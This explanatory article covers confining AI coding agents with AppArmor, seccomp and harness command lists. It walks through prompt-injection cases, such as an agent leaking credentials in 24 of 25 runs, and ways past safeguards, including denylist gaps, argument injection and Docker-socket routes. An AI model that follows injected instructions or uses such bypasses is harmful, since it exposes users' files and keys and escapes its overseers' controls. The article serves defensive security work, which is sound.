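# AppArmor and seccomp command allowlists for AI agents, and whether they contain prompt-injected actions

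## Why would an AI agent need restrictions from the operating system?

AppArmor and seccomp are features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that limit what a running program can do. AppArmor restricts which files, programs and network functions a program may use, and seccomp restricts which requests it may make to the kernel. Both predate AI agents by many years, and administrators use them to confine web servers, browsers and containers. They now matter for AI because an AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call services, edit files and run commands on an ordinary computer. A developer can ask an agent to fix a bug, and it will search the code, change files, run the tests and perhaps publish the result, often with nobody watching the individual steps.

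While working, an AI agent reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, bug reports and code documentation. Anyone who can write that text has some chance of influencing what the agent does next. Operating system restrictions reduce the damage when that happens. How much an agent needs them depends on how reliable the other safeguards are, chiefly the model's own resistance to such influence and the user's approval of each command.

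### From the model's output to a system call

A language model produces text, so on its own it "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI writes of the shell tool in its Responses API. The ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, carries out what the model proposes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command in a particular folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

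Suppose the model proposes `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. The harness starts a new process (a running instance of a program), typically a shell, which interprets command lines. The shell splits the line into a program name and an argument, finds the `cat` program on disk and has the kernel load it into a process. The running program then makes further requests to the kernel to open README.md, read it and write its contents to the output. Each of these requests is a system call. A Linux program cannot open a file, start another program or contact another machine without a system call, so the model's commands can affect the computer only through the kernel, however the model phrases them.

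A check can stand at several points along this path:

| Point on the path | Possible check | Information available to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Text enters the prompt | Scanner for planted instructions | The text, before any action exists |
| Harness receives a tool call | Command allowlist, automated reviewer or user approval | The command as written, and the user's request |
| Kernel starts a program | AppArmor rule on which programs may run | The path of the program file |
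| Program makes a system call | AppArmor rules on files and network functions; seccomp filter | The file or network function for AppArmor; the call's number and raw arguments for seccomp |
| Data leaves the machine | Proxy or firewall | The destination, and sometimes the content |

A check in the harness can compare a command with what the user asked for, but it has to predict from the command's text what the command will do. The kernel handles the actual operation but has no record of the user's request. A sandbox (an enforced boundary around a process) may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in shell tool, according to Bolin, and tools that the user adds from outside servers must supply their own protection.

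### Instructions planted in a file

Prompt injection happens when an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them. The injection is indirect if the attacker has no access to the agent and instead writes something the agent later reads.

Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a harmless case from March 2026. The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, suspected that agents were writing many of the submissions. The maintainer added a note to CONTRIBUTING.md, the file that explains how to contribute, inviting automated agents to put three robot emojis in the title of their submission in exchange for faster handling. Within 24 hours, 21 of 40 new submissions had the emojis. The maintainer guessed that another eight came from agents that had ignored the note, in which case about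 seven in ten agents complied.

The agents' users presumably wanted their projects on the list and had said nothing about emojis. Still, it is hard to call the agents defective, because a contribution guide exists to tell contributors what to do, and an agent that ignored such files would be less useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general difficulty, since agents are supposed to pick up new instructions as they work, for example from a tool's documentation. A wanted change differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it alters the task. An attacker who wanted a password file instead of an emoji would rely on the same behaviour.

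Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. A visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries stop this by fixing the query's structure before the visitor's text is added, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data.

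Harness developers and model providers try to add the distinction by labelling each stretch of text with its source, such as the user or a tool, and training models to give the sources different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models represent those labels internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening, the style of a passage overrode its label. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate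 rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

That result explains a weakness that others had already measured from models' outputs. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) placed a short question, such as what to call a group of crows, once among the model's instructions and once in the data it was to process. If the output contained the word "murder", the model had answered the question. The separation score is the share of questions that a model leaves unanswered in the data, out of those it answers when they are among the instructions. None of the models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, scored high, and prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) instead changes the architecture, rotating the numerical representation of data so that it enters the model in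 a different form from instructions. This improves separation scores, but still falls some way short of a parameterised query, which guarantees that data is not run as instructions.

Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against current agents. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with an automated reviewer switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable reviewer. But the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well attacks tuned to the newer ones would work. Persistence also helps attackers, because someone who can plant text in many places, or keep revising it, needs only one attempt to work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*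 puts the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones.

### Asking the user

If the model may be fooled, a person could check each command before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with this safeguard. It could read files freely but asked permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, a figure it was giving as 97% by August 2026. It also found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, which is usually called approval fatigue.

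Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may take more care with their own machines. Anthropic also published the result in support of making automated review the default in its product. Even so, the fall is what one would expect if repetition reduces attention, and a long agent session can produce many prompts.

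The automated reviewer, which is itself a language model, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That is far more than the testers blocked, but it still let about one in nine through. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a gatekeeper correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a component and recommend using deterministic information from outside the model.

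### Inherited rights and mandatory access control

By default, Linux does little to restrict the commands an agent runs. According to the Arch Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a new process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and loading a new program into the process doesn't change its real user ID. So when a developer starts an agent, the harness, the shell and `cat` all normally run as that developer. Even if `cat` needs to read only one file, it has the right to read every file the developer can, including the SSH keys that open connections to other machines. Another program run in its place could delete the developer's documents. Security engineers call such rights ambient because they apply to whatever the process does, regardless of the task.

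A prompt-injected agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker has no account on the developer's computer, but the agent does, and the kernel treats the agent's requests as the developer's own. David C describes language models as inherently confusable and concludes that designers should focus on limiting what a confused model can do.

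Ordinary file permissions cannot provide these restrictions because they are discretionary controls. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a standard 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines these as controls that the creator of an object may change. They keep users out of one another's files but do not protect users from their own programs, because a program that runs as the owner of a private file can usually make the file public. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that the kernel enforces, and the confined program cannot change them even for files that its user owns. A request then has to satisfy both the file permissions and the mandatory rules. AppArmor adds this kind of control to Linux. A seccomp filter is narrower. It is a set of system-call rules that a process loads and cannot later remove.

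Under the classic principle of least privilege, set out by Saltzer and Schroeder, the rules should give a program only the privileges its job requires. A developer can list the necessary permissions once for conventional software, because its job is more or less fixed, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one particular issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. A rule set that covers everything the agent might ever do will therefore permit far more than almost any single task requires.

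The rules also need a trustworthy place of enforcement. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the requirements for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. The danger was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs, so a barrier around the outside of the system would not help. An agent under an attacker's influence is in much the same position. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised ones. It had to meet three conditions:

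- The system always invokes it, with no route around the check.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

A language model cannot meet the second condition while it reads the attacker's text, and a harness can also fail to meet it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, so the access checks were not protected from the code they were meant to restrict. The kernel is better protected, because an ordinary process cannot rewrite kernel memory. But Anderson considered an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large to verify, and the source code of Linux now runs to tens of millions of lines. AppArmor and seccomp are therefore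 practical approximations of a reference monitor, and they depend on a kernel that nobody has fully checked.

### The threat model

An assessment of these mechanisms has to specify what the attacker can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) states the threat model now common in research. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source of text, knows how the defences work and can adapt to them, but does not control the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules. For AppArmor and seccomp, it makes sense to be more pessimistic about the model and assume that an attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads may fully determine the commands it proposes, but does not control the kernel or the policy.

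Assuming that an attacker controls every command the agent issues is pessimistic, since current models resist most injections. But any protection that remains under this assumption does not depend on the model's judgment. The assumption also covers cases in which the user passes on the attacker's text. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send out login credentials, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model had little reason to be suspicious because the instructions came from its user.

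The assumptions about the kernel and the policy are harder to satisfy. The threat model excludes attackers who can exploit an unpatched kernel flaw, though such flaws exist. The policy is safe from the attacker's control only if the agent cannot edit it and the person or program that writes it does not follow instructions from untrusted text.

Kernel rules would not have kept the robot emojis out of the submission's title, because an agent with permission to submit a project to GitHub runs the same programs and opens the same network connection whatever title it uses.

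## Why is a list of command names inside the agent's software a weak boundary?

Terminal agents, which work mainly by running shell commands, usually have some restrictions that don't involve the kernel. The harness checks each proposed command against lists of commands to refuse, run immediately, or ask the user about. This catches many bad commands, but it is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do.

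### Deny, ask and allow

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three lists. A denylist names commands the agent must never run, typically because they delete files or reveal secrets. A command allowlist names commands it may run without asking. Everything else falls into an ask list, which is mostly implicit, and the user or an automated reviewer decides whether to allow it.

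Claude Code's harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic notes in the documentation that a more specific rule gets no priority. If a developer denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing command. Instructions in a prompt cannot change the outcome, because ordinary code applies the rules.

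Each rule is a pattern. For example, `Bash(git log *)` matches any command that begins with `git log`. One line can hold several commands joined by operators such as `&&`, so Claude Code splits the line and checks each command separately. The line runs without a prompt only if every command is allowed, and one denied command blocks the whole line. Claude Code also strips certain prefixes that run another command, such as `timeout`, so a rule for `npm test` also applies to `timeout 60 npm test`.

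Other agents resolve conflicts between rules differently. The table is based on OpenAI's *Rules* for Codex, *Permissions* from the open-source agent OpenCode, and Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* and *Policy engine* for Gemini CLI.

| Agent | Rule that decides | Text that the rule has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | The whole command, with wildcards |
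| Codex | The strictest matching rule | The first words of the command |
| Gemini CLI | Blocked commands first; newer rules carry a numeric priority | The start of the command, or a regular expression |
| OpenCode | The last matching rule | The whole command, with wildcards |

In OpenCode, a broad allow rule at the end of the list overrides the deny rules above it, whereas in Claude Code the deny rules would still apply. OpenCode also allows every action by default except reading `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys. A user who only adds deny rules therefore has a denylist, and any command they did not think to block will run.

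### The text of a command and its effect

The same command can do different things in different places. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which conventionally deletes the files a build produced. The `make` program looks up what "clean" means in a project file called the Makefile. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. The command is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on its text would allow both or block both.

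Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but different code inside the tool. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Adding the checker from *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applies fixed rules and refers unclear cases to a language model, lowered the rate only to 69.6%. Across four reviewers built on language models, the rate ranged from 62.7% to 94.1%.

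A stricter reviewer did not solve this. When the researchers' own reviewer could see the conversation and the command but not the command's effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it lacked information that was in the tool's code.

The researchers built these tasks so that nothing in the command would look suspicious, which makes them close to a worst case. They also used SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 275 of which contain injected instructions. Without an approval step, 19.7% of SABER tasks ended in harm. With the five systems that judge text, the rate was between 14.8% and 18.8%, a modest improvement.

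Matching can also miss commands, because different texts can have the same effect. In a harmless example from OpenAI's documentation, a Codex rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, does not match if an option naming the repository comes before `view`, although the program does the same thing. When an allow rule misses a command, the user usually gets an extra approval prompt, but when a deny rule misses one, the command it was written to block can run.

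The harness also has to predict what the shell will run, which is difficult because variables, loops and substitutions can change a command just before it runs. If the prediction is wrong, a disallowed command could get through. In April 2026, *CVE-2026-6442* disclosed that faulty command validation in Snowflake's Cortex Code agent had let instructions in untrusted content run code outside the sandbox without the user's consent. Version 1.0.25 fixed the flaw.

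Codex splits a command line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words and simple operators. It treats anything more complicated as a single call to the shell, so rules for the individual commands inside no longer match. This is safe for allow rules, but rules that forbid a command also fail to match, and the sandbox has to limit the script. *Sandboxing*, which covers the agent in the Zed code editor, likewise calls command permissions "of limited use" for complicated scripts.

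### How incomplete are real denylists?

Chen and Lin set out to count the gaps in denylists that people use. They first had to define what a denylist is supposed to block, since it contains commands but its author presumably cares about their effects.

A deny rule can be defined as a function *r* that takes a command *c* with its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist *L* blocks the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule in *L*. This definition doesn't depend on what the command does. An operation *o*, by contrast, is a change in some part of the machine, such as the file system. If *s* is the state before the command runs and *s′* is the state afterwards, the command performs *o* when *s′* = *o*(*s*). Two commands that leave the same result therefore perform the same operation, even if they make different system calls.

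A denylist blocks an operation completely only if it covers every command on the machine that can perform it. One project's denylist had six rules about files with `.env` in their names, each naming a familiar program for displaying or searching text. All six commands would print the file's contents, so Chen and Lin infer that the list was meant to prevent that. Other programs on the same machine can also print the file, so the block is incomplete.

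Their pipeline, ShellSieve, finds such programs in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a program's manual and help text and proposes operations that the program could perform by itself with suitable arguments.
2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox and checks the effect. To test reading, it puts a random token in a new file and looks for the token in the program's output. To test deletion, it checks whether the file has gone.
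3. If a proposal fails, the model receives the error message and may revise the proposal, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve compares the operations each program can perform with those each denylist blocks. If an unlisted program performs a blocked operation, the list has a gap.

Because ShellSieve runs every proposal, the gaps it reports are real, though the model may fail to suggest others.

The researchers collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They tested the lists on a standard installation of Debian Linux for seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Of the denylists that blocked an operation at least partly, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed at least one program that could perform it, depending on the operation. The whole evaluation took three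 hours and $25 of model use, which an attacker could easily afford. Attackers can often read the list too, because many projects publish it with their code.

Professionally maintained lists can have such gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and a user's allow rules cannot exempt these programs from the automated reviewer. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

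The denylists in the study averaged about eight rules each. On average, a list would need another 217 commands to block reading completely, 54 to block deletion, and only three to block permission changes. A denylist's author could perhaps generate the 217 names automatically, but the finished list would also block programs the agent needs for other work.

Chen and Lin suspect that denylist authors often leave versatile programs off their lists for this reason. Programs that can perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because a program with more functions has more lists to get past. For most operations, less widely used programs were also more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that many denylist authors don't think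 of them.

The study counts a list as fragile if it misses even one program, and does not test whether an agent under attack would use that program. Some deny rules may also have nothing to do with security. OpenAI's documentation, for instance, suggests a rule that forbids one search program, and the stated reason is that the agent should use another. Chen and Lin's method would treat this rule as a failed attempt to stop the agent from reading files.

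Other limits make the results look better than they should. The seven operations leave out network access, so the study doesn't cover attempts to stop an agent from sending data elsewhere. The count of 217 is a minimum, since it includes only the programs the model listed. Most of the lists (1,629 of 1,709) came from small projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. More popular projects did somewhat better on several operations, but the rate of incomplete blocking stayed above 44% in every popularity group.

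### Allowlists and the problem of arguments

An allowlist doesn't have to name every dangerous program. If its author has never heard of a program, that program isn't on the list, and the harness asks the user or refuses to run it. Security engineers call this failing closed. Installing new software can open a gap in a denylist, but it doesn't change which names an allowlist with exact entries permits.

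How well a command allowlist works depends on what happens to unlisted commands. If the user is asked to approve them, approval fatigue weakens the protection, and Chen and Lin argue that the ask list largely turns into a second allowlist. Claude Code also has a mode that refuses such requests without asking, which makes the allowlist stricter but causes more false denials.

Allowlists also tend to grow during use. When a user permanently allows a command, the harness may save a rule that covers more than that command. In OpenCode, permanently approving `git status --short` may save a rule that allows every `git status` command. That rule is harmless, but a similarly broad rule for a more powerful program could permit much more than the user intended.

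A larger difficulty is that permission to run a program usually covers everything the program can do. In Gemini CLI, a rule that allows `git` covers every git command, from reading a project's history to publishing changes. Anthropic warns that some development tools are designed to run other commands inside a prepared environment, so a broad allow rule for such a tool permits any command that follows its name. Even a narrow rule for `npm test` permits any test code in the project, and a coding agent can normally edit that code.

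Arguments cause the same problem within a single permitted command. Many programs for searching files, managing versions and running tests have options that write to a file or start another program, and developers use these options for legitimate work. In argument injection, an attacker gets text into the argument list of a permitted program, and the program interprets the text as one of these options.

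If an agent has a general shell tool, the model writes the whole command, including its options. A check that looks only at the program's name will pass an allowed program even when its options are dangerous. Some harnesses are stricter and give the model a search tool that accepts only a search term, which the harness adds to a fixed command. But if the term begins with a hyphen, the program may parse it as an option. As in SQL injection, the program treats data as an instruction because of where it is placed.

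In October 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that unchecked arguments to pre-approved commands let attackers run code of their choice in three popular agents without the user's approval.

Harness developers can try to filter out the dangerous options. Trail of Bits expects this to fail, because blocking all options would make the programs useless, and blocking the right ones requires knowing every option of every permitted program. Such a filter is effectively a denylist inside an allowlist, and it brings back the problem Chen and Lin measured.

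Claude Code's documentation describes several checks that go beyond matching command names. A general allow rule for `find`, a program that searches for files, does not cover the options that delete files or run other programs. Claude Code also asks the user when a wildcard might expand into a dangerous option. Version 2.1.257 added a check on files that a command takes as input, and version 2.1.269 added one on files written through the program `tee`. Even with these checks, Anthropic describes patterns that constrain arguments as "fragile" and warns developers not to treat a deny rule as a security boundary. Cursor's *Agent Security* likewise describes that coding tool's approval modes, including its allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

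### Recommended defenses

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defense because its limits apply whichever program or option the agent uses. Anthropic gives similar advice for file and network restrictions that must hold however the model writes a command.

Where a sandbox isn't possible, Trail of Bits prefers dedicated handlers to a list of safe commands. A handler is a small piece of code that the developer writes for one task, such as searching a folder. It fixes the program and its options, checks the model's input, and starts the program directly without a shell. It also places `--` before the input, which by convention tells the program to treat everything after it as plain data. This works roughly like a parameterised query, but only for programs that follow the convention. It also can't help when valid input makes a harmful request, such as a search for passwords.

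The firm advises developers who keep an allowlist anyway to make it much shorter and check it against public catalogues of programs with unexpected abilities. It also recommends logging every command and asking the user to confirm when a series of tool calls looks suspicious.

In Codex's rules, "allow" means that a matching command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. An overly broad allow rule therefore also removes the sandbox that would have limited the damage, so these rules need to be especially narrow.

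### Why keep the lists at all?

Command lists take almost no time to run, but they can miss most dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues tested a simple list of 22 patterns on 549 commands. It took about a hundredth of a millisecond per command and blocked none of the 329 safe ones, but it caught only 17% of the 220 dangerous ones. A language model acting as judge caught 67%, but it also blocked 11% of the safe commands and took thousands of times longer. CARE, which analyses a command's structure and the files it names, caught 76% and blocked fewer than 1% of the safe commands.

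CARE's good result here is compatible with its poor one in Wu and colleagues' tests, because most of the dangerous commands in Liu and colleagues' collection show the danger in their text, whereas Wu and colleagues hid it in the project's files. Even the 22 patterns scored higher than CARE on a set of published exploit scripts, because the scripts used stock phrases for destroying data. An agent that makes an honest mistake is also likely to write a command in its usual form, since it has no reason to look for a wording that the list misses.

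Lists are also easy to read and review. A team can keep its rules with its code and discuss changes to them. Codex lets an author attach a reason to each rule, and examples of commands that should and should not match. It checks the examples when it loads the rules.

A list can also draw distinctions that are awkward to enforce in the kernel. `git log` and `git push` run the same program file, so a kernel rule about which programs may run applies equally to both. In the harness, a developer can allow the first and deny the second in two lines. This may be enough to stop an agent that was about to publish unfinished work.

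A list of command names may not be enough if the agent responds to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. Wu and colleagues' system attaches an instruction to each refusal, telling the agent to find a safer alternative and not to repeat the operation in another form. But this works only if the model follows the instruction, and an attacker may already have made that less likely. A kernel rule that protects a particular file applies regardless of which program the agent tries next.

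## How does AppArmor limit what an agent can run and touch?

An AppArmor profile is the set of rules for a program. Once a profile applies to an agent, the kernel checks each operation against those rules and refuses any that no rule allows. It checks after the shell has expanded variables and run substitutions, so nobody has to predict a command's effect from its text.

### From a text file to a kernel check

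AppArmor profiles are text files, conventionally stored in `/etc/apparmor.d`, which normally only an administrator can change. `apparmor_parser` compiles each profile into a binary table and loads it into the kernel. According to Ubuntu's manual page for `apparmor_parser`, loading requires the MAC_ADMIN capability, a privilege that ordinary users lack. An agent running under an ordinary developer's account therefore can't load a weaker version of its own profile.

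Compiling also keeps the checks fast. A profile may contain hundreds of path patterns, and trying each one whenever a program opens a file would be slow. Gruenbacher and Arnold (2007) explain in *AppArmor Technical Documentation* that the loader turns the patterns into transition tables. The kernel runs a path through the table once to get the combined permissions of all matching rules.

The opening line of a profile gives its name and, usually, the path of the program it applies to:

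```
profile coding-agent /usr/bin/coding-agent {
    # rules go here
}
```

When an unconfined process (one that no profile restricts) starts /usr/bin/coding-agent, the kernel finds the matching profile and applies it to the new process. If two profiles match equally well, the kernel refuses to start the program. A profile without a path doesn't attach automatically, but a developer can apply it by name with the aa-exec tool or through Docker, which runs programs in containers.

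The profile above attaches by path, so if a developer installs the agent in their home folder instead of /usr/bin, the profile doesn't match and the agent starts unconfined, without an error. Starting the agent by profile name avoids this.

Suppose a command under the profile, such as `cat`, opens a file. Based on the accounts in Ubuntu's *AppArmor* and by Gruenbacher and Arnold, the check works as follows:

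1. `cat` asks the kernel to open a name such as `notes.txt`.
2. The kernel finds the file, following any links, and checks the ordinary file permissions.
3. At a hook, a fixed point in the kernel's code where security modules can add their own checks, AppArmor looks up the profile of the process.
4. AppArmor computes the file's full path and runs it through the profile's table.
5. If the profile grants the requested access, the file opens. Otherwise `cat` gets a "Permission denied" error.

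AppArmor can only take access away. According to its *Profiles quick reference*, a rule cannot grant access that ordinary file permissions forbid. A profile also restricts processes that run as root, the administrator account, which is useful because agents in containers often run commands as root.

### Default denial, deny rules and modes

The kernel refuses and logs any access that the profile doesn't mention. If several allow rules match the same path, AppArmor combines their permissions, regardless of the rules' order.

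A deny rule makes an exception to a broader allow rule:

```
/home/dana/shop/**                   rw,   # read and write the project
deny /home/dana/shop/.git/hooks/**   w,    # but not the scripts git starts by itself
```

The second line matters because git runs these scripts automatically, perhaps later, when the developer uses git outside the agent's profile. A deny rule normally overrides any allow rule. In recent versions, rules can also have numeric priorities, and a higher-priority rule completely overrides lower-priority ones where they overlap, according to the AppArmor manual. Someone reviewing a profile therefore has to check for priorities as well as deny rules.

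AppArmor does not log explicit denials unless the rule uses `audit deny`. Logging them is usually worthwhile for an agent, because an attempt to read private keys may be the first visible sign of a prompt injection.

This describes enforce mode, the default. In complain mode, the kernel logs most violations but allows them, so that profile authors can find out what a program needs. A loaded profile that is still in complain mode gives an agent almost no protection. Explicit deny rules may still work in this mode, but according to the AppArmor manual, some kernels can't keep track of them and the compiler may remove them.

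Two other modes handle violations differently. Kill mode also terminates the offending process, while prompt mode refers the decision to a program outside the kernel and refuses access if that program doesn't respond. With an agent that runs hundreds of commands, prompt mode could easily bring back approval fatigue.

### Rules for files, capabilities, networks and sockets

A file rule consists of a path pattern and a set of letters:

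```
/usr/lib/**.so*          rm,    # read shared libraries and load their code
/home/dana/shop/         r,     # list the project folder
/home/dana/shop/**       rwk,   # read, write, create, delete and lock files
owner /tmp/agent-*       rw,    # temporary files, only if this user owns them
```

In an AppArmor path rule, `*` matches up to the next slash, and `**` also matches into subfolders. Write permission on a file includes permission to create and delete it, which ordinary Linux permissions control through the folder. In Gruenbacher and Arnold's design, AppArmor's rules don't restrict passing through folders or reading a file's metadata, so an agent can learn that a forbidden file exists and how large it is if ordinary permissions allow it.

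The `m` permission lets a process map a file into memory as executable code, which is how programs load shared libraries. Without AppArmor, read access would be enough to do this. Gruenbacher and Arnold consider `m` about as powerful as permission to execute the file under the same profile, because the loaded code runs with all the permissions of the process. So if an agent can write files in a folder and also load or execute them, it can add its own programs there under any name. Coding agents often need such a folder because they have to run what they've just compiled.

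Capabilities are pieces of root's power that Linux can grant separately:

```
capability net_raw,      # send raw network packets, as ping may need to
# deliberately absent: sys_admin, sys_module, mac_admin
```

An AppArmor capability rule only permits a process to use a capability it already holds. An agent that runs as an ordinary user normally has no capabilities, and the rule does not give it any. The AppArmor manual warns that some capabilities make the confinement merely advisory, for example by letting a process load new code into the kernel.

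Network rules can be broad or narrow:

```
# broad: any IPv4 stream connection, to any address
network inet stream,

# narrower alternative: create a socket, but connect only to a local proxy
network (create, getattr, getopt, setopt, shutdown) inet stream,
network (connect, send, receive) inet stream peer=(ip=127.0.0.1 port=3128),
```

These rules take IP addresses and ports, not domain names such as github.com. To allow particular sites, a developer has to send the traffic through a proxy that checks the names.

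The narrower rules also require both the kernel and the feature set declared in the profile to support addresses and ports. If either doesn't, the compiler may drop those details. In an example from the AppArmor manual, a rule for port 5555 on the local machine becomes permission for any IPv4 stream connection, and the log shows no denial because the wider access is allowed. An author who expected the agent to reach only a local proxy could have given it access to the whole internet. The parser can warn about rules that the kernel won't enforce, and its `--Werror` option makes compilation fail on a warning. Testing a connection from inside the profile is a sensible further check.

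Unix sockets connect programs on the same machine. Some have a path in the file system, and file rules apply to them. Others have no path, and `unix` rules apply:

```
deny /run/docker.sock                 rw,   # no requests to the Docker service
unix peer=(label=@{profile_name}),          # talk to programs under this same profile
```

The Docker service normally runs as root and outside the agent's profile, so an agent that can send it requests can have it open files the agent isn't allowed to open. AppArmor doesn't examine these requests, so it can't allow harmless ones and refuse others. Similarly, many developers use a helper program that holds their SSH keys in memory and signs on request. A rule that protects the key files doesn't stop an agent from using the keys through the helper's socket.

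### How execution modes build a command allowlist

Permission to execute a file includes an instruction about which profile the new program will run under. The letter before the `x` gives that instruction:

| Mode | What the new program runs under | If there is no matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| `ix` | The current profile | Does not apply |
| `px` | A separate profile for that program | The kernel refuses to start it |
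| `cx` | A child profile written inside the current one | The kernel refuses to start it |
| `ux` | No AppArmor restrictions | Does not apply |
| `pix`, `cix` | The separate or child profile | The current profile |
| `pux`, `cux` | The separate or child profile | No AppArmor restrictions |

A capital letter, as in `Px` or `Cx`, also makes the system's C library ignore environment variables such as LD_PRELOAD when the new program starts. The calling program could otherwise use these variables to load its own code into the new one.

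The following fragment uses a child profile to give the harness and its commands different rights. It leaves out the libraries and settings that real programs need.

```
profile coding-agent /usr/bin/coding-agent {
    network inet stream,               # the harness contacts the model's provider
    /usr/bin/bash        Cx -> tools,  # every shell it starts gets the child profile

    profile tools {
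        /usr/bin/bash         rmix,
        /usr/bin/cat          rmix,
        /usr/bin/git          rmix,
        /home/dana/shop/**    rw,
        # no network rule and no other programs
    }
}
```

When the model outputs a command, the harness starts `bash`, and the `Cx` rule makes the kernel switch the new process to the `tools` profile. If the shell then starts `cat`, the `ix` rule keeps `cat` under `tools`. If the shell tries to start a program that downloads files, the kernel blocks it because no rule allows it.

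AppArmor's execution rules are a true command allowlist because the kernel applies them whenever a process under the profile starts a program. An allowlist in the harness checks the command the model wrote, but not the programs that git or a test runner may then start. The AppArmor list therefore has to be longer. Git, for example, relies on smaller programs in its own folder, and ordinary git commands fail if the profile omits them.

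The child profile doesn't inherit the parent's network rule, so `git log` works under `tools`, while `git push` to another machine fails. The profile can't allow or deny the two commands by name, but it can deny network access, which only the push needs.

Shells can also run built-in commands and write a command's output to a file without starting a program. Execution rules don't apply to these actions, but file rules do. Many harnesses read and edit files with their own code, which runs under the `coding-agent` profile rather than `tools`, so both profiles need suitable file rules.

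Gruenbacher and Arnold recommend `ix` for most small shell tools. They argue that a separate profile for each tool would achieve little, because a general-purpose tool needs to read almost any file to be useful in scripts. With `ix`, the tool inherits the caller's profile, so it has the same rights as the task that uses it.

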